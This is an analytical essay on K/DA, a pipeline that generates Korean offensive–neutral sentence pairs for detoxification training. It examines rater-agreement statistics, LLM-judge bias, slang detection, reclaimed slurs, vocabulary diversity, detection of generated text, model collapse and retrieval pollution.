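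Those are good results, but choosing between two sentences is easier than the filter's real task, which is to decide about each candidate separately. A rater may easily see that calling someone a troll is ruder than calling them a master, yet be unsure whether "troll" is offensive enough to keep. The test didn't measure how often people would make the same decision about a single candidate.

Agreement among the raters looks much worse, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17 for consistency and 0.23 for implicit offensiveness. Jeon and colleagues suggest that people differ in what they find sarcastic or offensive, and that some raters didn't know the slang. Both explanations are plausible, but kappa can also be low because most answers fall into one category.

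Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a clear example with two examiners who judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%. But they had answered "yes" for nearly all the dogs, so they would have agreed on 86% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

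$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.883 - 0.858}{1 - 0.858} \approx 0.18$$

Kappa rose to 0.77 when Kowalska and colleagues changed the data so that about half of the answers were "yes" but kept the number of disagreements at seven. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the same effect in Fleiss' kappa, which is for more than two raters.

K/DA's figures of 86% average agreement with GPT-4 Turbo and a kappa of 0.17 are compatible only if at least four-fifths of the answers fell into one category. If 15 raters match GPT-4 Turbo 86% of the time on average, pairs of raters must match each other at least 74% of the time on average. With evenly divided answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be at least (0.74 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.48.

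One likely explanation is that the researchers recorded each answer as either matching GPT-4 Turbo's choice or not. About 86% of the answers would then be matches, and chance agreement would be 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. A kappa of 0.17 would mean that the raters agreed about 80% of the time. For implicit offensiveness, the same calculation gives about 86% agreement. The low kappas are therefore only weak evidence that people disagree about what K/DA should keep.

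*Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one category dominates. On the assumptions above, AC1 would be about 0.74 for consistency and 0.83 for implicit offensiveness. But a single number can still hide poor agreement on the rarer answer. In the example with the dogs, a separate measure of agreement was 94% for "yes" and only 22% for "no". For K/DA, it would help to know how well people agree on the candidates the filter should reject.

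GPT-4 Turbo and the raters differed most in their offensiveness scores. The raters gave 50 finished K/DA samples an average of 4.2, while GPT-4 Turbo gave 500 an average of 2.7. The samples were different, but chance would hardly ever produce a 1.5-point gap with samples of this size. Their consistency scores were close, at 3.9 and 4.1.

The raters' marking guide probably explains part of the gap, because under it any sentence that closely met at least one criterion got a 4. The raters may also have recognised insults that GPT-4 Turbo missed, in which case the filter is probably rejecting some good candidates. Having people and GPT-4 Turbo score the same sentences, including rejected ones, would show which explanation matters more. The raters' averages for overall and implicit offensiveness are identical to three decimal places, so the raters may not have distinguished much between the two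 scales.

### One model in three roles

GPT-4 Turbo wrote and filtered K/DA's main dataset, then scored the result. There is good evidence that models favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and every judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that many earlier studies confused bias with quality, since a model that gives better answers is right to prefer its own. The medical study partly avoids this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer.

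GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the candidates, so self-preference can't explain the differences between K/DA's three filters. A bigger problem is that the filter and the scorer make the same mistakes, which makes the filter look better than it is. If GPT-4 Turbo misclassifies an affectionate nickname as an insult, the filter keeps the sentence and the scorer gives it a 4. If it fails to detect a real insult, the filter discards the sentence before it can be scored.

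Some of the rise in implicit offensiveness from 2.09 to 2.62 is therefore almost guaranteed. The raters' 90% agreement with GPT-4 Turbo is better evidence that the filter works, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4 Turbo's own scores. Scoring with a different model would also help, but only if that model knows slang that GPT-4 Turbo doesn't.

### Slang that the judge doesn't know

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, tested how well models recognise new insults that look harmless. They collected 974 Chinese terms from slang websites, earlier datasets and posts on the social network Weibo. One is "Android", which some people use to call someone low-grade, in contrast to people who own Apple phones.

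A new word may have an offensive meaning for only a few people, so Cui and colleagues tested for public consensus. They searched Google for each term and gave the top nine results to Qwen3-Max, a large Chinese language model. If the model found an offensive meaning in those results, they added the term to the list. Human reviewers then checked the terms in two rounds.

This test is reasonable for avoiding false accusations, but it would probably exclude much of the slang K/DA is meant to capture. A word that only one forum's users understand may not appear in the top search results with its new meaning. By the time it does, many people outside the forum probably know that meaning.

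Cui and colleagues also built SeTox, a system that trains a small model to search the web when it meets an unclear term. They tested it and other systems on 490 offensive sentences containing terms from the list:

| System | Offensive sentences detected |
|---|---|
| Baidu moderation | 0% |
| Perspective API | 5.9% |
| Tencent moderation | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud, comment moderation | 21.2% |
| Alibaba Cloud, user-content moderation | 26.3% |
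| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before SeTox training | 62.1% |
| SeTox 7B without search | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without search | 91.8% |
| SeTox 7B with search | 92.9% |

SeTox got this result without calling everything offensive. The test also had 134 harmless sentences, and the paper's accuracy figures imply that SeTox got 132 of them right. GPT-4o seems to have got all 134 right, so its errors were missed insults.

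Most of SeTox's improvement came from training. The base model detected 62.1% of the offensive sentences, and training without search raised this to 87.6%. Search added another 5.3 points. The 484 offensive training sentences with new terms and the 490 test sentences add up to 974, so the test terms were probably not in the training data. The model seems to have learned to flag odd uses of ordinary words, even without having learned what they meant.

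Search helped more with terms that the base model couldn't explain, where it raised detection from 85.2% to 94.1%. It also corrected some of the model's reasoning. For example, a Chinese phrase that literally means "ice deep underground" sounds like the word for "mentally ill", and people use it to mock odd behaviour. Without search, the model correctly flagged a sentence containing the phrase but explained it as an insult about being emotionally cold.

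The test may be easier than real moderation. A language model wrote the example sentences, with instructions to express the offence only through the listed term. The list also depends on Google results, which gives a system that searches Google an advantage. Even with search, SeTox sometimes looked up the wrong part of a sentence, or got a term's meaning right but misjudged the sentence containing it.

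GPT-4o's 56% can't be applied directly to GPT-4 Turbo and Korean forum slang. But it does suggest that K/DA's filter could lose new words more often than old ones. Suppose 30% of the offensive candidates contain slang the judge doesn't know, and the filter keeps 56% of those but 90% of the others. The share with unfamiliar slang then falls to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.56}{0.30 \times 0.56 + 0.70 \times 0.90} \approx 21\%$$

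The filter would thus remove some of the newest vocabulary, which is what K/DA retrieves posts to find.

Comments from K/DA's text store that use the unfamiliar word would also help this filter. They would avoid the need for web search, which SeTox requires to judge new posts without retraining. Requiring comments from different threads to use the word with the same insulting meaning would test for consensus within a single community and help exclude words that one person had misused or invented.

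### Taking a vote

A developer can also use several judges. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues used six: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2 9B and two dedicated moderation tools. A text counted as hateful if at least four of them said it was. They chose four after trying different thresholds on 14,385 posts from HateXplain, a dataset that people had labelled:

| Votes needed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
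|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 78.4 | 67.8 | 95.9 | 79.4 |
| 4 of 6 | 82.6 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 82.1 |
| 5 of 6 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 80.4 |
| 6 of 6 | 67.6 | 85.2 | 30.7 | 45.1 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that people had labelled hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the judges flagged. Four votes gave the highest F1 score, which combines the two. This suits *PersonaHate* because it uses texts with fewer than four votes as examples of harmless text, so missed hate speech would mislabel training data just as false alarms would.

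A filter like K/DA's should probably require five votes, because wrongly accepting a candidate puts a bad pair into the training data, while wrongly rejecting one only means discarding it and generating another. On these figures, going from four votes to five would reduce the share of wrongly flagged texts from about 26% to 18%.

Flagging text when at least four of six judges agreed gave an F1 score of 82.1, barely higher than the 81.8 that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku each scored alone. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. If six judges were each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, four or more would wrongly flag the same harmless text less than 2% of the time. In the HateXplain test, the figures imply that the vote wrongly flagged about 24% of harmless posts. Either the judges share many mistakes, or they all disagree with HateXplain's labels in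 the same way.

The threshold might also be different for generated text. Before the test, Zhang and colleagues removed HateXplain's "offensive" category, which contained many of the borderline posts. The false-alarm rate also can't have stayed at 24% for the *PersonaHate* texts, since the judges labelled only 13.9% of all of them hateful.

A check with human annotators was more encouraging. Three people labelled each of 400 generated texts, chosen to include both clear and disputed cases. Their majority label matched that of the six judges 87.0% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.727). All three people agreed on 281 texts, and the judges matched them on 276 of these (98.2%).

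That leaves 119 texts on which the people disagreed. The judges must have matched the majority on 72 of them, or about 61%, which isn't much better than chance. Implicit insults are more likely than plain abuse to cause disagreement, so K/DA's candidates may include many such texts.

Four of the six judges had also generated some of the texts, but this doesn't seem to have made a large difference. Gemma 2 was one of the four, and the vote labelled 15.3% of its texts hateful, close to the rates for open models that weren't judges. Each judge also had only one vote in six, so any bias towards its own writing mattered only when the others were nearly evenly split.

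K/DA could more cheaply use two or three models from different developers as judges and send the candidates they disagree about to people who know the community. The judges would also need a different question, because *PersonaHate*'s judges looked for hatred or violence towards groups, which doesn't cover an insult about someone's Rummikub skills. Adding judges won't help with new slang if none of them can interpret it.

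### Reclaimed slurs

The same word can be an insult or a sign of friendship, depending on who says it. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them by using it for themselves with pride or affection. Derogatory Detection receives only the neutral sentence and the candidate, with no information about the speaker.

Toxicity classifiers often mistake harmless queer slang for abuse. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two classifiers on harmless examples of this slang. One flagged 7.8% of them and the other 31.2%, and examples with reclaimed slurs had the highest toxicity scores.

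Members of a targeted group don't always agree on how to label a post. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, LGBTQ people or women, and at least five members of the relevant group labelled each post. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur. Alpha, like kappa, can be low when most answers fall into one category, but interviews with seven of the annotators also pointed to real differences in their experiences. The annotators were recruited through networks for AI researchers, so they may not be typical of their communities.

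*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on the same posts, and none agreed reliably with the community's labels. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better.

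Results from MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition on recognising reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in tweets, vary a lot by language. The system in Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, scored an F1 of 0.81 on reclaimed uses in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether a tweet's author belonged to the LGBTQ community and used what it had learned to help classify the tweet. In Italian and Spanish, this did only about as well as a strong standard classifier.

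None of these studies covers Korean. K/DA prompts its generator to write something offensive, so a slur in a candidate is probably an insult. But if every example of the word in the detoxifier's training data is an insult, the detoxifier will probably remove the word from friendly posts as well.

A stricter filter can't fix this, because the missing examples are harmless. A developer could add real posts in which community members agree that the word is friendly, and use each post unchanged as its own correct output. The annotators in the *IYKYK* study often disagreed, so some posts would have no agreed answer and should stay out of the training data. It seems better to leave those posts alone or ask a moderator than to have a detoxifier rewrite them.

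## Checking the data against real usage

K/DA's filters and scoring scales rate one sentence or pair at a time. A dataset can do well on all of them and still differ from what people write, for example if a third of its insults are the same word. To detect this, a developer has to compare the whole dataset with a sample of real posts.

Generated text can drift further from real usage over time, and the drift can start at several points. The generator may use fewer different insults than people do, or repeat a few too often. It may use a real slang word in the wrong sense, or give it to a speaker who would never say it. The filters may discard unfamiliar expressions more often than familiar ones. Generated posts can also get into the text store, where the next search may retrieve them as if they were real. The choice of communities may also have excluded some usage before any text was generated.

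### Models that repeat the same insults

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, studied the first two problems most directly. They had five models write toxic versions of neutral sentences, trained a small detoxifier on each resulting dataset, and tested every detoxifier on ParaDetox's human-written test set. The neutral sentences came from ParaDetox for one group of datasets and from negative film reviews in SST-2, a sentiment dataset, for the other.

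| Neutral sentences | Writer of the toxic half | Distinct insults | Non-toxicity | Similarity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | People | 390 | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 8B | 342 | 0.827 | 0.620 | 0.434 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 72B | 293 | 0.850 | 0.634 | 0.451 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 8B | 320 | 0.794 | 0.645 | 0.428 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 32B | 367 | 0.863 | 0.623 | 0.455 |
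| ParaDetox | Cogito v1 8B | 310 | 0.868 | 0.619 | 0.459 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 353 | 0.864 | 0.481 | 0.322 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3 72B | 326 | 0.826 | 0.559 | 0.362 |
| Film reviews | Qwen3 8B | 363 | 0.812 | 0.544 | 0.349 |
| Film reviews | Qwen3 32B | 386 | 0.868 | 0.490 | 0.338 |
| Film reviews | Cogito v1 8B | 371 | 0.875 | 0.472 | 0.334 |

Every generated dataset did worse than the human one. J fell by 5% to 11% with the same neutral sentences and by 25% to 33% with film reviews, so the paper's headline drop of up to 30% comes entirely from the film reviews.

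Pletenev and colleagues blame the models' narrow vocabulary. Qwen3 32B used one common swear word 15,413 times. The same word appears 2,678 times in the human data, where the most frequent term appears 6,080 times. The prompt asked for profanity where possible, which probably narrowed the vocabulary further. K/DA's prompt instead asks for community slang and supplies examples of it, so this result is a poor guide to K/DA.

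### Is vocabulary really the cause?

The number of distinct insults predicts J poorly. Qwen3 32B's film-review data had 386, almost as many as the human data's 390, but scored only 0.338. On average, the film-review datasets had more distinct insults than the other generated ones (360 versus 326) but a much lower J (0.341 versus 0.445). Among the five generated datasets that used ParaDetox's neutral sentences, the correlation between distinct insults and J is about −0.06, though five datasets are too few to rule out a moderate link.

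The film-review detoxifiers removed offence about as well as the other models trained on generated data, with an average non-toxicity of 0.849 compared with 0.840. They preserved less of the original content, with an average similarity of 0.509 compared with 0.628. Pletenev and colleagues suggest that adding insults to an already negative review tends to distort its meaning, which seems right. The test set probably matters too, because film reviews cover different subjects from those in ParaDetox.

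Vocabulary is a more plausible explanation for the smaller gap. When the neutral sentences came from ParaDetox, similarity hardly changed and most of the loss was in non-toxicity, as we would expect if the detoxifier's training data lacked some of the insults in the test. But the human-trained detoxifier's toxic training sentences came from the same collection as the test sentences, so it had the advantage of training on the same kinds of posts as well as the same words.

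Overuse of favourites can be measured separately from the number of distinct terms. The effective number of terms is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

where p is each term's share of all uses. Four terms used equally often give 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of uses and the others for 1% each, the result is only about 1.2.

Pletenev and colleagues print counts for the five most common terms in three of the datasets. The effective number of terms, calculated from these counts, is 4.1 for the human data, 4.2 for Llama 3 8B and 3.7 for Qwen3 32B, out of a maximum of 5. The most common terms were therefore spread about as evenly in Llama's data as in the human data, and less evenly in Qwen's. Yet with ParaDetox's neutral sentences, the detoxifier trained on Qwen's data scored higher than the one trained on Llama's (0.455 compared with 0.434). The counts leave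 out hundreds of rarer terms, where the human data may well be more varied.

The paper's count of leftover insults is also weaker evidence than it looks. After detoxifying the test set, the human-trained model left 34 distinct insults in its output, and the others left between 36 and 49. Each insult is counted once, however often it remains, so a model that leaves the same swear word in 200 sentences looks better than one that leaves 34 rare insults in one sentence each.

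The other is a "human evaluation" that used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, as the judge and involved no people. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 preferred the human-trained detoxifier's output in 51% to 62% of comparisons, and the low end of that range is close to chance.

A direct test would be to replace the rarer insults in the human pairs with the most common one and train on the result. If J fell by about 0.03, repetition would account for most of the gap between human and generated data. Generated insults are repetitive and make somewhat worse training data, but until someone runs this test, it is unclear whether the repetition fully explains the difference.

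### What models invent when asked for slang

A model's output can also vary a lot, but in the wrong ways. In *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, Siyang Wu and Zhewei Sun compared 58,197 slang usages generated by GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. Each generated usage had a term, a definition and an example.

The dictionary had a fairly even mix of new words and old words with new meanings, while both models mostly made up new words. GPT-4o's new words had an average of 2.4 to 2.6 meaningful parts, compared with 2.0 for people's and 1.7 for Llama's.

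One sentence in the paper gives the opposite impression by reporting that GPT-4o, when free to choose, produced only 3 coinages in 1,000 attempts. This is almost certainly a slip, since the sentences on either side of it describe too many coinages and too few reused words. The paper's random sample of five terms from that set includes the coinages "jugglework", "techtime" and "cringeflash". If only 3 terms in 1,000 were coinages, the chance of drawing at least three of them would be less than one in a million. Wu and Sun probably meant 3 reused words, although even that seems low, because "doomscroll", also in the sample, was already in common use.

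The subjects differed too. The dictionary's definitions were often about sex and profanity, while GPT-4o's were about things like energy, excitement and laughter. Wu and Sun suggest that safety training steers models away from taboo subjects.

Some of these differences may come from the comparison. The prompts called for novel slang, which encourages new words. People may also coin plenty of words like "cringeflash" that nobody repeats, but a dictionary contains only the ones that caught on. K/DA avoids much of the problem because the neutral sentence sets the subject and the retrieved comments supply words that people already use. The bias towards coinages is still a good reason to check that every unfamiliar word in a candidate appears in the text store.

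The models' reused words also varied less in how far their new meanings were from their ordinary ones. Wu and Sun measured this distance, which averaged 1.14 for people's slang (standard deviation 0.21) and 1.23 for GPT-4o's (standard deviation about 0.12). People use both obvious and far-fetched slang, whereas GPT-4o tends to stay at one fairly inventive level. An average alone would miss this, so it is worth comparing the spread as well.

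How often GPT-4o repeated itself depended heavily on its sampling settings. With the ordinary amount of randomness, its 1,000 attempts contained only 353 unique entries. With more randomness and a cut-off for the least likely words, 765 were unique and followed the instructions. More randomness could also make a model misuse words more often, so a developer who tries it with K/DA should recheck the meanings.

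### The wrong sense or the wrong speaker

Counting words can't detect real slang used in the wrong sense, as in K/DA's rewrite of the wish for a sister. A detoxifier trained on this kind of misuse learns a false translation and will apply it to real comments that use the word correctly.

Generated text can also use slang with the right meaning but attribute it to an unlikely speaker. Suppose the neutral sentence is a grandmother's remark about her hiking club, and the offensive version calls a slow walker a "noob", a gaming word for a beginner. Few people in her position would say that. This mismatch probably harms a detoxifier less than a wrong meaning does, because the correct rewrite is the same whoever is speaking. It does more harm with words whose meaning depends on the speaker, such as reclaimed slurs, and in training data for a detector, which could learn to associate an insult with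 the wrong community.

No published work seems to measure how often either mistake happens in generated pairs. A developer can estimate this with little effort by mixing 20 real comments with 20 generated sentences for each common slang term and asking members of the community which ones use the term wrongly. The real comments provide a baseline, because people misuse slang too.

### Filters that prefer familiar words

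If the judge fails to detect unfamiliar insults, filtering would remove some of them even if the generator's vocabulary were perfectly realistic. Judges may also favour unsurprising text in general.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) used perplexity to measure how hard different texts were for a model to predict. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely next words or parts of words. Llama 3.1 8B's median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers to general questions, 2.6 on other models' answers and 7.0 on people's answers. The paper also cites earlier work in which judges favoured their own writing more when its perplexity was lower. If K/DA's judge has the same tendency, the candidates that most resemble real posts are at a disadvantage.

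The way to check this is to work out the retention rate separately for each term. Suppose 100 candidates contain a new word and 15 of them pass, while the filters keep 30% of candidates overall. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

so the new word is more than three standard errors below the average. That doesn't prove the filter is biased, since the generator may simply misuse the word a lot. Someone who knows the word would have to read the 85 rejected candidates, which should take less than an hour.

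### Counting terms fairly

Counts of distinct terms depend on how much text there is. Heaps' law describes the usual pattern:

$$V(n) = K n^{\beta}$$

Here V is the number of different words in a text of n words, and K and β are constants fitted to the data. If β is 0.6, a text ten times as long has about four times as many different words (10^0.6 ≈ 3.98). Schaffelder and Gatt fitted this curve to answers by people and by 12 models, and found that vocabulary grew much faster in the human text.

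A developer should therefore compare samples with the same number of words. Qwen3 32B's output contains 367 distinct insults, fewer than the human data, despite having far more opportunities for variety. Its five most common insults appear 27,758 times in total, compared with 14,458 for the top five in the human data.

A list of known insults also works poorly for counting new slang, because words missing from the list aren't counted in either sample. It is better to start from recent real comments and compare how often each word occurs in them and in the generated text. If a word occurs 40 times per 10,000 words in the generated data and 5 times in real comments, the generator uses it eight times as often as real commenters do. Words that are common in real comments but missing from the generated data matter even more, because the detoxifier gets no training on them. In Korean, the program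 should first separate words from their particles and endings, or it will count one insult as several.

For K/DA, the developer should calculate the effective number of terms from all the slang terms, not just the top five. The developer should report it alongside the distinct count, since a dataset can contain hundreds of insults, most of which appear only once.

### A classifier that looks for generated text

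Word counts miss differences in tone, grammar and length. A more general check is to train a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated texts, then measure how well it tells new ones apart. If it is right only 50% of the time, it has detected no difference.

The accuracy has a useful interpretation. If D is the smallest share of the generated texts that would have to change for their distribution to match the real one, then the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

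$$\frac{1 + D}{2}$$

An accuracy of 75% therefore means that at least half of the generated text doesn't match real usage in kind or proportion. The true share may be higher because a better classifier might find more differences. For the same reason, an accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier is weak.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, ran this check on nine open models that imitated real users' replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. When the prompt included a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. The best combinations of techniques lowered this to 75–85% for most of the stronger models.

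Their step-by-step results are encouraging for K/DA because real text in the prompt seems to improve realism more than a description of the speaker does. Describing the user made little difference or even made the replies easier to detect. Adding ten of the user's real replies cut detection accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and retrieving the user's relevant earlier posts cut it by another 2 to 10. K/DA may see a smaller gain because it retrieves other people's comments.

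The effect of fine-tuning is less clear. Pagan and colleagues found that it helped some models but made the text from others much easier to detect. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), fine-tuned models wrote the posts most like human ones, but classifiers could still detect them.

Toxicity remained one of the most useful clues throughout, and on X and Reddit it became more important after the other differences shrank. The importance scores don't show whether the models' replies were too polite or too rude. Either way, the offensiveness that K/DA tries to imitate seems to be one of the hardest things to reproduce.

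More realistic replies were less similar in content to what the users had written. On Reddit, for example, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Pagan and colleagues then had each model write 20 replies and chose either the one that looked most human or the one closest in meaning to the real reply. The two methods picked the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. For K/DA, this suggests checking pair consistency first and then choosing the most realistic candidate from those that pass, because the reverse order could leave very few good pairs.

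The real and generated texts have to be comparable, or the classifier will learn irrelevant differences between them. Real comments for K/DA should have the same length limits as the generated ones and cover similar subjects. They should also not be in the text store, because otherwise a generator could look realistic just by copying retrieved comments. All versions of a neutral sentence should go into the same set, either training or test.

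It helps to know which features distinguish generated text from real text, because some differences matter more than others for training a detoxifier. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compares standard grammatical features as well as mentions of other users, links, emojis, capital letters, offensive words and nonstandard spellings. Generated text with no misspellings is a minor problem if the detoxifier can already handle them, but text that never includes respelled profanity leaves out a type of offence that the detoxifier needs in its training data.

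### Raters who know the community

People are worse than classifiers at this task. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), more than 1,000 participants tried to tell bots' posts from people's in discussion threads and did poorly. A general reader's failure to tell the difference is therefore weak evidence that a text is realistic.

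The ratings of *PersonaHate* show how to read such tests. Zhang and colleagues mixed generated texts with real posts from HateXplain, hid the sources, and asked annotators to guess which were which. The annotators took 59.0% of the generated texts for human writing, but they also took 77.5% of the real posts for human writing, so the first figure partly reflects a tendency to answer "human" whatever they saw. Their overall accuracy was 59.2%. By the formula above, they detected a difference of at least 18%, compared with at least 50% for a classifier that is right three-quarters of the time.

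The annotators also rated naturalness from 1 to 5. Generated texts averaged 4.06 and real posts 4.47, a gap too large to attribute to chance. They rated each text after guessing its source, so calling a text artificial may have led them to give it a lower score. The generated texts were short monologues written for a character study, while HateXplain's are posts from Twitter and Gab, so the format could have revealed the source of some texts.

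Zhang and colleagues don't describe the annotators as members of any particular online community. This matters less for *PersonaHate* than for K/DA, because its goal isn't to reproduce one forum's slang. With K/DA, a rater from outside the forum may find a sentence natural even though regulars would know that the insult went out of use two years ago.

Community members should judge whether the slang has the right meaning, whether people still use it, and whether someone on that forum would say it about that subject, instead of the broader question of whether a text seems human. Some of the texts should be real, as in the test of *PersonaHate*, to serve as a baseline. If members call 15% of real comments outdated, 20% for generated ones is a fairly good result.

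The sample can be fairly small. Zhang and colleagues used 400 texts per test because about 385 are enough to estimate a percentage to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. With 100 texts, the margin is about 10 points, which is still precise enough to find a serious problem.

### When generated posts get into the text store

K/DA assumes that the comments in its text store were written by people. That could stop being true if a developer enlarges the store with the pipeline's own output, or if the forums fill up with bot posts. The generator would then learn slang from generated text.

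The earliest research on this problem studied training. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety and eventually produce text unlike the original data. They called this model collapse. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) explain the mechanism with a die. If ten rolls contain no 2 and we reweight the die to match them, it will never produce a 2 again.

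The same thing can happen to rare slang. If K/DA's pipeline would use a word in one pair out of 5,000, the chance that none of 7,555 pairs contains it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^{7555} \approx 0.22$$

A new store made only from those pairs would have lost the word permanently. Common words would rarely disappear this way, so most of the lost words would be rare or new.

Researchers disagree about how worrying model collapse is. Schaffelder and Gatt note that definitions of the term vary and are sometimes inconsistent, but they consider the loss of variety a robust finding. As a remedy, they tested fine-tuning Llama models on answers from four models instead of one. They then measured the original 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity on the fine-tuned model's answers, where higher values mean less predictable answers. Average perplexity was 1.26 after training on one model's answers,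 1.38 after training on four models' answers and 2.68 after training on people's answers.

Using several sources helped, but it closed less than a tenth of the gap with human data. The single source was also a Llama model, so some of the benefit may come from giving Llama less text generated by Llama models rather than from variety.

These results apply only partly to K/DA. Model collapse concerns what a model writes after training on generated text, and in a K/DA pair the generated text is only the detoxifier's input. Too little variety there would make the detoxifier miss insults, but it wouldn't directly make its own sentences repetitive. Wu and Sun's experiments show what can happen when the generated text is the output. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on GPT-4o's coinages, its own coinages went from 1.7 parts to about 2.0, closer to GPT-4o's pattern.

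Retrieval can produce a similar loss without any training. Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing company, had models answer questions from web pages, turned the answers into new articles, and put those among the pages for the next round. At first, ten answers to a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch named different people. After five rounds, each replacing one original page with a generated article, all ten answers named exactly the same people, and some of the original favourites had disappeared.

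The answers became essentially identical in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations. Even one generated article could start this convergence, because the models cited their own articles more often than other pages, including pages of similar quality. The answers didn't converge when Druck and Smith added no generated articles.

The 79.6% figure probably overstates the risk in practice. It combines three kinds of simulation. None of them added new human writing, and one replaced every original page after the first round. It is also easier to converge on one answer to a question than on one insult for thousands of different sentences.

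Whether generated text replaces real text or is added to it makes a big difference. In the earlier invented example, one round of filtering cut the share of slang unfamiliar to the judge from 30% to 21%. If each round's output became the whole store for the next, and candidates reflected the store, the share would fall to 14% and then 9% over the next two rounds. If half of every new store were fresh real comments with the original 30%, the share would settle at about 23%. The fresh comments would keep the filter's bias from building up, though they wouldn't remove it.

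Search results can contain a larger share of generated text than the store they come from. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added generated articles to the web pages found for 1,000 questions. When half of the pages were generated, generated pages made up 68% of the top ten results with a keyword search and 76% with a language model as the ranker. When two-thirds were generated, they made up about 80% with both methods. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the high share of generated pages.

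The generated articles did well because they combined material from the original pages and included useful search terms. Misleading articles that Yu and colleagues generated without the original pages did much worse. When these made up two-thirds of the pool, they took up 19% of the top results from keyword search and almost none of the top results from the language model. Search seems to favour close matches to the query more than generated text as such.

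This is a problem for anyone who adds K/DA's output to its store. The first filter selects candidates with nearly the same content as the neutral sentence, so a search for that sentence will tend to rank them above real comments. The 7,555 finished pairs would make up only 7.5% of the combined store, but they could easily be the top results for a neutral sentence that the pipeline has used before. The pipeline would then give the generator its own earlier insults as examples of current slang. Consistency and offensiveness scores could stay high throughout, as accuracy did in the web experiment.

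A developer can avoid this by storing generated sentences separately and deleting any collected comment that closely matches one. Comments from other people's bots are harder to filter out. Suppose 5% of a forum's comments are generated, and a detector correctly classifies 80% of both real and generated comments. It would flag 4% of all comments correctly and 19% wrongly, so more than four in five deleted comments would be real. The detector would probably also mistake some unusual slang for machine writing, which would remove comments the store needs.

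The earlier check that a word appears in different threads seems safer than judging each comment, provided it counts only established accounts. It would delay the newest slang a little, and bots that copy a real insult would still get through. But a copied insult does little harm, because the word is real and the check is mainly needed to stop words that only a model has ever used.

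## Training a model on the pairs and testing it

Jeon and colleagues used their pairs to train Ko-LLaMA3-Luxia-8B, a Korean language model with 8 billion parameters. They divided the 7,555 pairs into 6,055 for training, 750 for validation and 750 for testing. They used instruction tuning, in which each training example consists of an instruction, an input and the correct answer. The instruction was to detoxify the sentence, the input was the offensive half of a pair and the answer was the neutral half.

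For comparison, they trained the same model on K-OMG and on translated CADD, and also tested it without extra training (the "untuned" model). Each training run took six GPU-hours, so repeating these experiments would take little compute.

Jeon and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the offensive versions of a neutral sentence in the same part of the data. If they split the pairs at random and a test pair had one other offensive version, that version had an 80% chance of being in the training set. With two other versions, the chance that at least one was there is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. The model would then have been trained to write the exact answer to that test pair, which would inflate its results on K/DA's own test set.

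### Why the scores belong together

Dang and D'Elia describe two crude baselines from the PAN competition that show how misleading a single score can be. The "Delete" baseline only removes words on a list of toxic terms, so a ranking by offensiveness alone would favour it. It turns "That clown missed the bus" into "That missed the bus", which is harmless but doesn't make sense. The "Duplicate" baseline returns the comment unchanged, including the insult, and would be favoured by a ranking based on consistency alone. K/DA's results include neither baseline.

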